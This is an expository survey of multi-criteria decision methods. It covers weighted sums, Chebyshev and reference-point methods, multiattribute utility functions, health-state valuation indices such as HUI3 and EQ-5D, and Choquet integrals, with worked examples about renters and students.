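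In problems that involve choosing a combination of items, such as which projects to fund, unsupported options typically outnumber supported ones, according to Könen and Stiglmayr, and *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025) notes that their number may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. But when a set contains thousands of options, most unsupported ones have a supported option nearby, so a weighted sum can still find a close substitute. Sayın (2024), in *Supported nondominated points as a representation of the nondominated set*, tested this on two standard problems, filling a knapsack and assigning people to tasks, and found that the supported options almost always represented the whole set well. In *Supportedness in Multi-Objective Minimum Cost Flow Problem* (2026), Könen and Stiglmayr found the same for networks that carry goods, provided that they kept all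 the supported options and not only those at the corners of the hull. In a small set, such as four flats, an unsupported option may have no supported option close to it.

### Bending the terms

S loses because the weighted sum treats value as proportional to score. Multiplying the scores, which gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms, puts S first, with a product of 14 × 12 × 11 = 1,848 against 18 × 10 × 10 = 1,800 for each of the others. The lead is fragile, since changing from equal weights to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 gives P the higher geometric mean. A logarithm is only slightly curved between 10 and 18, and a more strongly curved function would let S win under a wider range of weights.

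For any undominated option in a finite list, some additive value function makes that option best. The proof uses a value function for each criterion with a kink at the option's score on that criterion. Each point above the kink adds 1 to the value, and each point below it subtracts K, where K is a large number.

1. The option itself is exactly at the kink on every criterion, so its total is 0.
2. Any rival with different scores must be worse on at least one criterion, because otherwise it would dominate the option. Let d be the smallest such shortfall in the list. Every rival then loses at least K × d.
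3. Let G be the most that any rival gains from the criteria on which it is better. If K is larger than G divided by d, every rival's total is below 0, and the option wins.

The list must be finite because otherwise the shortfalls could be as small as one likes, and no K might be large enough.

K doesn't have to be large for S to come first. Suppose that points below S's scores of 14, 12 and 11 count one and a half times as much as points above them. P is 4 points above S on criterion 1 and 3 points below it on the other two together, so its total is 4 − 1.5 × 3 = −0.5. Q gets 6 − 1.5 × 5 = −1.5, and R gets 7 − 1.5 × 6 = −2. S has a total of 0, so it comes first.

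*On Bi-Objective convex-quadratic problems* (2018) includes a short proof that strictly increasing transformations of the criteria leave the undominated set unchanged, so curving the scales this way can't make a dominated option undominated. Whether an option is supported, however, depends on how the analyst has scored the options. Rescaling a criterion linearly doesn't change which options are supported, but curving its scale can move an option from the inside of the hull to its surface.

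The theorem implies that an analyst who is free to draw any curves for an additive value function can justify any undominated option. S wins when the curves have a kink at its scores, but that is no reason to choose S, because a kink at P's scores would make P win. The analyst therefore has to derive the curves from questions about the criteria, such as bisection or trade-off questions, before anyone looks at which option they favour.

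If a client keeps preferring S, the analyst can stop adjusting the weights and examine the scores. If the scores are raw figures, the remedy is to measure the client's value curves. If they already include those curves, the client may like balance for its own sake. That preference is about how the scores combine, so it requires one of the models of interacting criteria.

### Distance from an ideal point

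Ideal-point methods compare each option with a perfect one. The ideal point has the best level available on each criterion separately, a definition found in *Augmenting Bi-objective Branch and Bound by Scalarization-Based Information* (2023). Usually no option reaches it. In Lust's example it is (18, 18, 18), and the options fall short of it as follows:

| Option | Shortfall on each criterion | Total shortfall | Largest shortfall |
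|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 8, 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Q | 8, 0, 8 | 16 | 8 |
| R | 8, 8, 0 | 16 | 8 |
| S | 4, 6, 7 | 17 | 7 |

Choosing the option with the smallest total shortfall is the same as using a weighted sum with equal weights, and it ranks S last. The Chebyshev method instead chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest, which is S. In general, it multiplies each shortfall by a weight and minimises the largest result.

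Under this rule, the points that tie with each other form a corner instead of a straight line, and a corner can fit into a dent that a straight line would pass over. Every undominated option can win with the right weights. For S, weights of 1/4, 1/6 and 1/7 make all three weighted shortfalls equal to 1. Another option could do as well only if none of its weighted shortfalls exceeded 1, but then it would have to match or beat S on every criterion, and no other option does. The same method works for P, which has no shortfall on criterion 1, if the analyst moves the ideal point slightly out of reach, say to (19, 19, 19).

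Because the method considers only the largest shortfall, it can't distinguish S from an option with scores of (13, 12, 11), which S dominates. Analysts usually fix this by adding a small fraction of the weighted total, which breaks ties without otherwise affecting the choice. The method also violates independence, as does the planner who judges timetables by their lowest rating.

A more serious problem arises if the analyst takes the ideal point from the list of options. Adding an option with scores of (30, 0, 0) moves the ideal point to (30, 18, 18), and the largest shortfalls become 12 for P, 16 for S and 18 for the new option. P now ranks ahead of S because of an option that ranks below both. As with normalised scores, the remedy is to fix the reference levels without looking at the options.

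Reference-point methods ask the person for the levels they would like to reach. A renter might name a rent of £1,100, a 25-minute commute and a quiet street. The computer finds the flat closest to these targets by Chebyshev distance, and the renter looks at it and revises the targets. Kaliszewski, in *Weight versus reference point multiple criteria decision making methods*, shows that such methods can technically be reduced to methods based on weights, though the two require different information from the decision maker. Many people will find it easier to name a target than an exchange rate. But a target doesn't show how much more rent the renter would pay for a quieter street, so the computer's choice still depends on how it scales missing the rent target against missing the noise target.

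De Weer and colleagues tested Pascoletti and Serafini's method, a close relative of the Chebyshev method. It starts from a reference point and moves in a fixed direction until it meets the trade-off curve. Varying the starting point can reach every undominated design. The method filled in most of the gap in the curve for the L-shaped bracket. On a standard measure, the area that its designs together dominate, it did about 3 per cent better than the weighted sum on the bracket and about 1 per cent better on a beam that had to be light and stiff. These differences are small because the measure covers the whole curve, so a missing stretch in the middle lowers it only slightly. The gap would matter more to a designer who wanted a design from that stretch.

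They also tested a method that optimises one criterion and sets limits on the others. It can reach every undominated design too, but it returns nothing if the limits are too strict for any design to satisfy.

### Four formulas on two curves

Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, removed the complications of real engineering by using trade-off curves with known formulas. There are two criteria, each running from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Both curves go from (0, 1) to (1, 0). One bulges towards the ideal point at (0, 0), so every design on it is supported. The other bulges away from it, so only the two ends are supported. Frommann sampled each curve at 10,001 points and had four formulas choose the best design:

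- The weighted sum.
- The Chebyshev method with a small tie-breaking term.
- Desirability functions, which convert each criterion into a score between 0 and 1 and then take a weighted geometric mean.
- Fuzzy logic, which grades each criterion as desirable, tolerable or undesirable and combines the grades with if-then rules. The user sets a target compromise instead of weights.

Each formula has one main setting, and Frommann ran it through 99 values from 0.01 to 0.99.

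On the curve that bulges away from the ideal, the weighted sum chose one of the two ends at every weight. Lower scores are better, and the most balanced design scores 0.56 on both criteria, so its weighted sum is always 0.56. If the first criterion has weight w, the ends have weighted sums of w and 1 − w, and one of these is always 0.5 or less. The choice jumps from one end to the other at w = 0.5, so an engineer who moved the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 would go from the worst possible result on one criterion to the worst possible result on the other.

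The other three formulas reached designs in the middle of this curve. The Chebyshev method selected designs along nearly its whole length. Desirability functions concentrated on balanced designs and avoided the ends, where one score is 0 and so the geometric mean is 0. Fuzzy logic spread its selections almost evenly.

On the curve that bulges towards the ideal, all four methods could select designs in the middle, but they didn't do so equally often. The weighted sum selected an end for about half of its 99 weights, because the curve's slope runs only from −8/3 to −1/3, and any weight below about 0.25 or above about 0.73 corresponds to a slope outside that range. The Chebyshev method favoured balanced designs only slightly, desirability functions favoured them much more strongly, and fuzzy logic now selected almost nothing else.

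Frommann distinguishes between which designs a formula can reach and how many settings lead to each one. Even if every design is reachable, an engineer who picks a setting without much thought is likely to get a design that many settings produce. The same distinction applies to the weighted sum. An option is supported if some weights select it, but those weights may be a tiny share of the possible ones.

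Frommann concludes that no formula is best for every purpose and that engineers should choose one based on how they want to trade off the criteria. The test used only two criteria, with the same settings for both. It also somewhat favored the fuzzy formula, because the target compromises were always on the curve, which a designer doesn't normally know in advance. Even so, the formula's results depended heavily on the wording of its rules. Under one rule in the main version, a design was desirable if both criteria were tolerable, meaning close to their targets. When Frommann changed "desirable" to "tolerable", every choice on the outward-bulging curve moved to the same end.

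## Adding scores when outcomes are uncertain

So far the renter has known what each flat is like. Suppose a letting agent assigns the flats in a new block by lot. Half the flats total 9 on the renter's value function and half total 3.5. Should the renter enter the draw or take flat B, which totals 6 for certain?

The draw averages 6.25, more than flat B's 6. But a value function only has to put outcomes that are certain in the right order, and the logarithms of the totals give the same order. With logarithms, the draw averages 1.72 and flat B gets 1.79, so B ranks higher. The totals and their logarithms are both correct value functions for this renter, and we can't choose between them from a ranking of certain outcomes. Values obtained by bisection don't settle the question either, because a renter who can compare the sizes of two improvements may still dislike taking chances.

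### What a utility function adds

A utility function is a value function whose average also ranks gambles correctly. *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) explains how to find one. The analyst asks the renter to choose between getting a particular flat for certain and a gamble between the best and worst possible flats, and varies the chance of getting the best flat until the renter is indifferent. That chance is the particular flat's utility.

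Suppose the renter's answers are 0.7 for flat B, 0.95 for the flats that total 9 and 0.35 for those that total 3.5. If we replace each flat in the draw with the gamble the renter considers equally good, the draw gives a 0.95 chance of the best flat half the time and a 0.35 chance the other half, or 0.65 overall. Flat B is as good as a 0.7 chance, so the renter should take B.

The 0.65 is the draw's expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. The method dates from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work in the 1940s. Abbas derives it from five rules. Under these rules, a person can list the possible outcomes with their probabilities, rank them, state the probability at which a gamble between a better and a worse outcome is as good as one in between, swap an outcome for an equally good gamble, and choose the gamble with the higher chance of the better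 result. Anyone who maximises some other score breaks at least one of the rules. Some gambles can be ranked easily without utilities, for example when the worst result of one is better than the best result of another.

An analyst who already has a value function can turn it into a utility function by asking about gambles on the total. Abbas gives an example with two payments, x this year and y next year. The person values them at x + βy, where β is a discount factor, so for certain payments adding is right. If the person's caution about the total follows an exponential curve, with γ measuring how cautious they are, the utility function is

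U(x, y) = −e^(−γ(x + βy)) = −e^(−γx) × e^(−γβy),

which is a product. If the caution follows a logarithmic curve, U is log(x + βy), which is neither a sum nor a product of separate terms. The ranking of certain payments is the same in both cases.

### Two coin tosses

An additive utility function adds one term per criterion:

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ.

Each u runs from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best and may be curved, and the weights k add up to 1. To see when this is right, suppose that rent and noise are the only criteria and that two letting agents each offer the renter a coin toss:

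- All or nothing: a cheap, quiet flat on heads and an expensive, noisy one on tails.
- One of each: a cheap, noisy flat on heads and an expensive, quiet one on tails.

Both agents offer an even chance of low rent and an even chance of quiet. They differ only in how they pair rent with noise. Preferences satisfy additive independence if the renter is indifferent between such tosses for any two levels of rent and any two levels of noise.

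Anyone with an additive utility function must be indifferent between the all-or-nothing toss and the one-of-each toss. The first has an expected utility of ½(k₁ + k₂) + ½ × 0, and the second has ½k₁ + ½k₂, which is the same. Changing the weights or making the terms nonlinear makes no difference, because the expected value of a sum depends only on the probabilities for each criterion separately. With more criteria, the condition for an additive utility function is that preferences between gambles depend only on those separate probabilities.

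Many sensible people would fail the test. One renter may prefer one good feature and one bad, because something is then sure to be good. Another may think that low rent is no use in a flat where nobody can sleep, and would rather gamble on getting both low rent and quiet or neither. Both renters can still add scores when they know what each flat is like, as the example of the two payments shows.

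### Utility independence and the multiplicative form

A weaker condition covers both renters. Keeney (1971), in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, introduced utility independence and showed that the additive utility function is a special case of the forms it allows. A criterion is utility independent of the others if preferences between gambles on it don't depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. For example, an employer may be about to move its office, with an even chance that the renter's commute will be 20 minutes or 70. The renter's choice is consistent with utility independence if they would accept a guaranteed 50 minutes instead, whatever the rent and noise level.

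Utility independence is stricter than preferential independence, which requires the same only when outcomes are known for sure. Abbas points out that if health and wealth are each utility independent of the other, a person's willingness to gamble with money must be the same whether they are sick or healthy. In one of Abbas's examples, a cancer patient violates this condition by being risk neutral about money when quality of life is at its best and risk averse at any lower level. A person's preference between two gambles may also switch just once as another attribute changes. For example, a buyer choosing between two houses of uncertain quality might prefer one below some level of wealth and the other at or above it.

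Keeney and Howard Raiffa showed that if every group of criteria is utility independent of the rest, the utility function is either additive or multiplicative. The multiplicative form is

1 + KU = (1 + Kk₁u₁) × (1 + Kk₂u₂) × … × (1 + Kkₙuₙ).

Here k₁ is the utility of having the first criterion at its best and everything else at its worst. The renter gives it by naming the chance of a cheap, quiet flat that would be as good as a cheap, noisy flat for certain. K describes how the criteria interact, and the analyst calculates it from the other constants. When every criterion is at its best, U and all the u's are 1, which for two criteria gives 1 + K = (1 + Kk₁)(1 + Kk₂), and therefore

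K = (1 − k₁ − k₂) / (k₁k₂).

If the two k's add up to 1, K is 0 and the utility function is additive. Otherwise the renter prefers one of the two tosses:

| | Both k's are 0.4 | Both k's are 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| K | 1.25 | −0.82 |
| Utility | 0.4u₁ + 0.4u₂ + 0.2u₁u₂ | 0.7u₁ + 0.7u₂ − 0.4u₁u₂ |
| All or nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One of each | 0.4 | 0.7 |

With both k's at 0.4, quiet adds 0.4 to the utility of an expensive flat and 0.6 to that of a cheap one. Low rent and quiet are complements, because each is worth more when the renter also has the other, and the renter prefers an even chance of getting both or neither to getting exactly one. With both k's at 0.7, quiet adds 0.7 in an expensive flat but only 0.3 in a cheap one. The criteria are then substitutes, and the renter prefers getting exactly one. *Multiattribute utility satisfying a preference for combining good with bad* studies utility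 functions for people with this second preference, who are averse to any risk in which good results come together and bad results come together.

When both k's are 0, the utility function is u₁ × u₂, so a flat with one criterion at its worst is no better than one with both at their worst.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplicative form into a sum, as it did for the weighted geometric mean, so a multiplicative utility function ranks certain outcomes exactly as some additive value function does. Two renters can share the same additive value function and still disagree about the coin tosses because one is more willing to gamble on the total. Calling rent and noise "complements" can therefore describe a renter's attitude to risk as much as any relationship between the two criteria.

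### One constant for every group

The multiplicative form has a single K, so it treats the criteria as either all complements or all substitutes. But a home buyer who works remotely might see a quiet street and a spare room as complements, and a garden and a nearby park as substitutes.

The multilinear form allows for both. It requires only that each single criterion be utility independent of the rest, with no condition on groups. For three criteria it is

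U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₃ + k₁₂u₁u₂ + k₁₃u₁u₃ + k₂₃u₂u₃ + k₁₂₃u₁u₂u₃.

The constant for a pair of criteria is the utility of having both at their best and everything else at its worst, minus their individual k's. If the garden and the park are worth 0.2 each and 0.25 together, their constant is −0.15. If the street and the spare room are worth 0.1 each and 0.4 together, their constant is +0.2.

The multilinear form requires many questions because it has one constant for every group of one or more criteria. With n criteria, that makes 2ⁿ − 1 constants, or 7 for three criteria, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. One of them follows from the others because the best outcome has a utility of 1. The multiplicative form needs only n constants.

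If utility is multilinear, adding scores can be invalid even when outcomes are certain. For example, if U = 0.3u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.2u₁u₂ + 0.2u₃, a point of u₁ is worth 1.5 points of u₃ when u₂ is 0 and 2.5 when u₂ is 1. This violates preferential independence, which adding requires.

### Which utility functions fit a sum

Suppose an analyst has checked that a person's preferences over certain outcomes fit an additive value function. Abbas and Sun (2015), in *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence*, worked out every utility function the person could then have, provided that it rises strictly with each criterion when the others are at their best. All of them, and no others, have what Abbas calls the Archimedean form:

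U = a × ψ⁻¹[ψ(l₁ + (1 − l₁)u₁) × … × ψ(lₙ + (1 − lₙ)uₙ)] + b.

ψ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and ψ⁻¹ is its inverse. The analyst rescales each single-criterion utility using a constant l, applies ψ, multiplies the results and applies ψ⁻¹ to the product. The constants a and b keep U between 0 and 1. Like the multiplicative form, this formula ranks outcomes that are certain in the same order as a sum. If ψ is a straight line, the formula reduces to the multiplicative form with criteria that are complements. With other curves, the criteria can also be substitutes.

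So additive preferences over outcomes that are certain leave one curve undetermined. In Abbas's example with two criteria, X and Y, a person gives a utility of 0.4 to the outcome with X at its worst and Y at its best, and 0.2 to the outcome with X at its best and Y at its worst. They also answer questions about gambles on each criterion while the other is at its best. These answers fit a family of utility functions, one for each setting of ψ, which imply different trade-offs between X and Y. The analyst picks the setting that matches the trade-offs the person makes.

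If there are three or more criteria, preferential independence holds, and one criterion is utility independent of the others, the utility function must be additive or multiplicative. Assuming a multiplicative form without checking these conditions is riskier. In Abbas's simulations, it led to the wrong choice about a quarter of the time when the true function was Archimedean.

### The Health Utilities Index

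Health economists score each state of health, with 1 for perfect health, 0 for being dead and negative numbers for states worse than death. They multiply the score by the number of years a patient spends in that state to get quality-adjusted life years, then average over a treatment's possible results. Averaging treats the scores as utilities. In *Valuing Health Outcomes*, Feeny, Krahn and colleagues (2016) list what this requires: length and quality of life must be utility independent of each other, people must give up the same proportion of their remaining years for a given improvement however many years they have, and utility must be linear in years. They cite substantial evidence against these assumptions. Many analysts treat the result as a useful index of health instead of a utility.

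The scores themselves also combine several criteria. The Health Utilities Index Mark 3 describes health by vision, hearing, speech, ambulation (walking), dexterity, emotion, cognition and pain, each with five or six levels. That makes 972,000 possible states, far too many to ask about. Its developers, at McMaster University in Canada, built a multiplicative function from interviews. Feeny, Furlong and Torrance, in *What were they thinking when providing preference measurements for generic health states*, describe the procedure:

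1. Interviewers in Hamilton, Ontario, asked 504 people to imagine living in various states for the rest of their lives, with the same home, income, friends and family.
2. Each person placed 14 to 18 states on a "feeling thermometer" that ran from least to most desirable.
3. For four to nine of those states, the person chose between the state for certain and a gamble between perfect health and either death or the worst state. The interviewer varied the odds until the person was indifferent.
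4. The researchers fitted a curve that converts thermometer readings into utilities from gambles.
5. They took the weights from "corner states", in which one attribute is at its worst and the other seven are perfect, and solved for the interaction.

*Development of the Incontinence Utility Index* explains that its corner states start from perfect health and put one attribute at its worst because people find this easier to imagine than one perfect attribute with everything else at its worst. The paper therefore works with losses of utility, which reverses the rule about the sum of the weights. The renter with both k's at 0.4 loses 0.6 when either criterion falls from best to worst while the other stays at its best. The two losses add up to 1.2, and for losses a sum above 1 means the criteria are complements.

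The interaction is strong in the Japanese version. Noto, Shiroiwa and colleagues (2020) interviewed 1,043 people in five cities for *Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions*. On a scale where the worst state is a loss of 1, the worst level of vision alone is a loss of 0.58, hearing 0.46 and cognition 0.63. The eight losses add up to 4.50, but an additive function needs them to add up to 1. The interaction constant is −0.998, close to its minimum of −1, so the function is very nearly a pure product.

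With these figures, losing both sight and hearing lowers utility by 0.58 + 0.46 − 0.998 × 0.58 × 0.46 = 0.77. Adding the two losses would give 1.04, which is worse than the worst state. Scaling all eight weights down so that they add up to 1 would avoid that, but then blindness alone would lower utility by only 0.13. In the coin-toss test, an even chance of losing both senses or neither has an expected utility of 0.61 on this scale, compared with 0.48 for an even chance of losing one or the other.

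The original Canadian function predicted well. A separate group of respondents valued 73 states directly, and *Multiattribute and single-attribute utility functions for the health utilities index mark 3* (2002) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.88 between their answers and the formula's scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In Japan the figure was 0.74 for 53 states. Both tests compare average scores for each state. Feeny, Krahn and colleagues report weaker results for people valuing their own health. Patients having or awaiting hip replacements gave their current health an average of 0.65 in gambles, against 0.55 from the formula, and agreement for individual patients was generally poor.

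Some of the interaction may come from the interviews. Half the Canadian respondents said they focused on two of the eight attributes, and another 21 per cent on three. The question asked whether "one or two" characteristics mattered most, which may have encouraged the answer of two. Someone who attends to the two worst problems on a card will barely register a third, so their answers will look like those of a person for whom health problems overlap. The method also gets its single interaction constant from the corner states and the ends of the scale, so it can't detect a pair of attributes that behaves differently from the rest.

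Even so, Feeny and colleagues report that studies of all three versions of the index, an Australian family of questionnaires and four questionnaires for particular conditions consistently rejected the additive function in favour of the multiplicative one. The studies of generic questionnaires all found that the attributes were complements.

### Additive scores for the EQ-5D

The EQ-5D, another widely used health questionnaire, has taken the opposite approach. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version has three levels for each dimension, and the newer one has five, so the newer one describes 3,125 health states. Researchers ask the public to value a sample of states, usually by time trade-off, in which people say how many years of full health would be as good as, say, ten years in a given state. They then use regression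 to fit a formula, called a value set, to the answers. According to Schneider, Devlin and van Hout (2024), *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK*, the usual model for the five-level version is additive with 20 coefficients, one for each level below the best on each dimension.

Scoring the three-level EQ-5D has long required adjustments to the simple sum. Paul Dolan's 1997 value set for the UK subtracts an extra 0.081 for any departure from full health and another 0.269 if any dimension is at its worst level. Each deduction applies once, however many problems the person has. The worst level of pain alone lowers the score by 0.736 and the worst level of anxiety or depression alone lowers it by 0.586, but the two together lower it by 0.972 instead of 1.322. The extra deductions are a crude way of making the dimensions complements. Feeny and colleagues count them as indirect evidence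 against the additive form, and note that a 1999 study that fitted a multiplicative function to the three-level EQ-5D also found complements.

Most newer value sets leave out interaction terms. For England, Feng, Devlin and colleagues (2017), in *New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets*, fitted models with and without interactions to the answers of 996 people. The value set in the companion paper, *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, uses the 20 separate coefficients, without interactions. *EQ-5D-5L value set for Norway* reports that "multiplicative" models predicted slightly better than additive ones, but these models also have no interactions between dimensions. They multiply each dimension's weight by a number for the level of the problem and then add the five results.

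Earlier studies gave mixed results on whether interaction terms improve the fit, according to *International comparison of experience-based health state values at the population level*, which left the terms out because they need more data and are harder to interpret. The surveys may be part of the reason for the mixed results. Feeny and colleagues point out that researchers often chose the health states to value so that they could estimate every coefficient of an additive function. Such a sample may contain too few of the combinations that would reveal an interaction, so a weak interaction effect in it is poor evidence for adding the scores.

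The UK has a new value set. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) reports 1,200 interviews covering 102 health states. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments are worth their cost, confirmed in August 2026 that it will adopt the set, according to ABPI's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*. The Office of Health Economics, a research group, notes in *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* that the worst state scores −0.57, almost the same as the old −0.59, but milder states now score higher on average.

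The form of the function matters most for patients with several conditions. In the Japanese figures, restoring sight is worth 0.58 to someone who is otherwise healthy and 0.31 to someone who is also deaf. In an additive value set, curing a given problem is worth the same whatever else the patient has. Someone who thinks a deaf patient's sight should count in full may prefer an additive value set on grounds of fairness between patients, but the interviews asked people only about their own health.

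## Criteria that interact

Suppose a renter lives in a flat that is noisy and far from work. They would pay £50 more a month for a short commute alone, and £50 more for quiet alone. If they would pay £150 more for both, the criteria interact positively, because together they are worth more than the sum of their separate values. If they would pay only £70 more for both, the criteria interact negatively.

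The previous section used "complements" and "substitutes" for preferences between gambles, which may reflect a renter's attitude to risk. Here the renter knows what every flat is like, so risk plays no part. If an extra £50 matters equally at any rent, no additive value function fits an answer of either £150 or £70, because the renter's trade-off between rent and commute depends on the noise. Choosing better criteria sometimes removes the interaction. When it doesn't, or when the criteria can't be changed, the formula has to allow for the interaction.

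### A weight for every group of criteria

Grabisch's 1996 survey, *The application of fuzzy integrals in Multicriteria Decision Making*, gives the example of a school that grades students in mathematics, physics and literature, each out of 20. The school cares more about science, so it weights the subjects 3:3:2. Student A comes first with 15.25 despite being weak in literature, followed by student C with 14.63 and student B with 12.75. The school would rather rank C first, because C has no weak subject.

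Grabisch's remedy is to give a weight to every group of subjects as well as to each subject:

| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.45 |
| Physics | 0.45 |
| Literature | 0.3 |
| Mathematics and physics | 0.5 |
| Mathematics and literature | 0.9 |
| Physics and literature | 0.9 |
| All three | 1 |

A set of weights like this is a capacity. The empty group weighs 0, the full set weighs 1, and adding a criterion to a group never lowers the group's weight. Mathematics and physics together weigh 0.5, less than the 0.9 sum of their separate weights, so they interact negatively. Literature interacts positively with either mathematics or physics, because each of those pairs weighs 0.9 and the separate weights add up to only 0.75.

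The Choquet integral turns the marks and the capacity into a total. It takes its name from the mathematician Gustave Choquet, who developed the theory of capacities in the 1950s. For student A, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Sort the marks from lowest to highest: 10 in literature, 16 in physics, 18 in mathematics.
2. All three marks reach 10, so multiply 10 by the weight of all three subjects. This gives 10 × 1 = 10.
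3. Only physics and mathematics reach 16. Multiply the increment from 10 to 16 by the weight of that pair, which gives 6 × 0.5 = 3.
4. Only mathematics reaches 18. Multiply the last increment by its weight, which gives 2 × 0.45 = 0.9.
5. Add the results to get 13.9.

In general, if the sorted scores are s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₙ and μ is the capacity, the total is

s₁ × μ(all criteria) + (s₂ − s₁) × μ(criteria that reach s₂) + … + (sₙ − sₙ₋₁) × μ(criteria that reach sₙ).

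For student B the total is 10 + 2 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.3 = 13.6, and for student C it is 14 + 1 × 0.9 = 14.9.

| Student | Mathematics | Physics | Literature | Weighted sum | Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 16 | 10 | 15.25 | 13.9 |
| B | 10 | 12 | 18 | 12.75 | 13.6 |
| C | 14 | 15 | 15 | 14.63 | 14.9 |

C is now first. A drops because, above 10, A's marks come only from the two sciences, and that pair has a low weight.

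### From the weighted sum to the lowest score

Several familiar rules are Choquet integrals with a particular capacity. If the weight of every group equals the sum of its members' weights, the integral is the weighted sum. With weights of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, student A's total is 10 + 6 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.375 = 15.25, as before.

If every group except the full set weighs 0, only the first step counts, and the total is the lowest score. The planner who judges timetables by their worst rating uses this rule. If every group with at least one member weighs 1, the total is the highest score. A capacity close to the first extreme favours balanced options, including some that no weighted sum can select.

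If a group's weight depends only on how many criteria it contains, the result is an ordered weighted average, which Ronald Yager proposed in the 1980s. It assigns weights to positions in the sorted list of scores, not to criteria. For example, a school might give the lowest mark a weight of 0.5, the middle one 0.3 and the highest 0.2, whatever the subjects. Student A then gets 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 16 + 0.2 × 18 = 13.4, B gets 12.2 and C gets 14.5. In the corresponding capacity, any one subject weighs 0.2 and any two together weigh 0.5.

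A capacity can also limit a student's total. If every group of subjects without literature has weight 0, the total cannot exceed the literature mark. Grabisch calls this a veto, though it limits the total instead of blocking a verdict.

Different capacities can suit different customers. Grabisch describes a 1991 project at Mitsubishi Electric to design a small audio speaker using seven criteria, including impressions of lightness and precision. With one kind of capacity, the integral favoured highly original speakers that might have weak points, while with another it favoured well-balanced speakers for the average consumer.

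### How important is literature?

With so many weights, it is hard to tell how much one criterion matters overall. Literature has a weight of 0.3 on its own, but it adds 0.45 to the weight of either science alone and 0.5 to the weight of the two sciences together.

The Shapley index, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for game theory, averages these contributions. The three subjects can join a group one at a time in six different orders. Literature joins first in two orders and adds 0.3, joins second in two and adds 0.45, and joins last in two and adds 0.5. Its index is the average, 0.42. The same calculation gives 0.29 for mathematics and 0.29 for physics, and the three indices always add up to 1.

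This is an odd result for a school that cares more about science. Grabisch kept the 3:3:2 ratio between the weights of single subjects, but the interactions made literature the most important subject on average. The interactions were also less necessary than the example suggests. A plain weighted sum with the Shapley indices as weights gives 14.08 for A, 13.92 for B and 14.71 for C, the same order as the Choquet integral. The school can rank these three students without any interaction if it accepts that literature should count for more than either science.

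Marichal, in *An axiomatic approach of the discrete Choquet integral as a tool*, gives a case in which no weighted sum would do. Four students have marks in statistics, probability and algebra:

| Subject | Student a | Student b | Student c | Student d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 19 | 19 | 11 | 11 |
| Probability | 15 | 18 | 15 | 18 |
| Algebra | 18 | 15 | 18 | 15 |

The examiner regards statistics and probability as partial substitutes. For a student who is good at statistics, algebra is a more useful second strength than probability, so a ranks above b. For a student who is poor at statistics, probability matters more than algebra, so d ranks above c. As with the four jobs described earlier, no additive value function fits both preferences.

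The Choquet integral can represent both preferences. Grabisch's capacity works unchanged when statistics and probability replace the two sciences and algebra replaces literature. The totals are 18.15 for a, 16.95 for b, 15.5 for c and 15.95 for d.

The interaction index extends the Shapley index from single criteria to pairs. It runs from −1 to 1, and negative values indicate substitutes. When literature is absent, mathematics and physics together weigh 0.4 less than the sum of their separate weights. When literature is present, each science adds 0.6 on its own, but both together add 0.7, which is 0.5 less than the sum of 1.2. The index for the pair is the average of these two differences, −0.45. The index for either science paired with literature is +0.10.

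### Marichal's four conditions

Many formulas could combine scores with a weight for every group. Marichal proved that the Choquet integral is the only one that meets four conditions:

1. The total is linear in the weights of the groups. If the analyst replaces a capacity with the average of two others, each option's total becomes the average of its two totals.
2. Raising a score never lowers the total.
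3. Changing all the scores in the same way changes the total in that way too. Doubling every score and adding 5 doubles the total and adds 5.
4. An option with a perfect score on one group of criteria and zero on all the others gets a total equal to the weight of that group, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The third condition separates the Choquet integral from the multilinear form described in the previous section. Suppose two criteria weigh 0.4 each alone and 1 together. The Choquet integral is then

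0.4s₁ + 0.4s₂ + 0.2 × min(s₁, s₂),

and the multilinear form has the product s₁s₂ in place of the minimum. An option that scores 0.5 on both criteria gets 0.5 from the Choquet integral but 0.45 from the multilinear form. If the scores are marks, it seems wrong that a student with the same mark in everything should end up with a different overall mark.

The first condition is harder to defend. Marichal's reason for it is to keep the model as simple as possible. Without it, other formulas qualify. For example, with a suitable capacity for three criteria, the total could be the lower of the third score and the average of the first two. The theorem gives an analyst who has decided to weight groups of criteria a reason to use the Choquet integral, but it provides no evidence that a client's preferences fit that formula.

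### Correlation is a poor guide

Grabisch lowered the joint weight of mathematics and physics because students who are good at one are usually good at the other, but this correlation among students does not show what the school values.

Marichal distinguishes correlated criteria from substitutes. A table of marks can show that two subjects are correlated, but whether they are substitutes depends on the opinion of the person deciding. Even so, Marichal recommends a lower joint weight for correlated criteria as well as for substitutes, and other authors reason similarly. Corrente, Greco and Słowiński (2012), in *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations*, suggest that a car's top speed and acceleration interact negatively because fast cars usually accelerate well, and that speed and price interact positively because a fast, cheap car is unusual.

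Fast, cheap cars are rare, but a buyer may still value one at exactly what its speed is worth plus the money saved. If correlations between criteria determined the weights, the weights would change whenever the market did, even if the buyer's tastes stayed the same. The same problem arises when an analyst normalises scores against whichever options are available.

Correlation matters when two criteria measure the same thing. If the school wants general quantitative ability, and the mathematics and physics marks both reflect it, adding the marks counts that ability twice. The school can check for this by asking whether a good physics mark is worth less in a student who is already good at mathematics. If it wants students who can do both, the answer should be no, however closely the marks are correlated.

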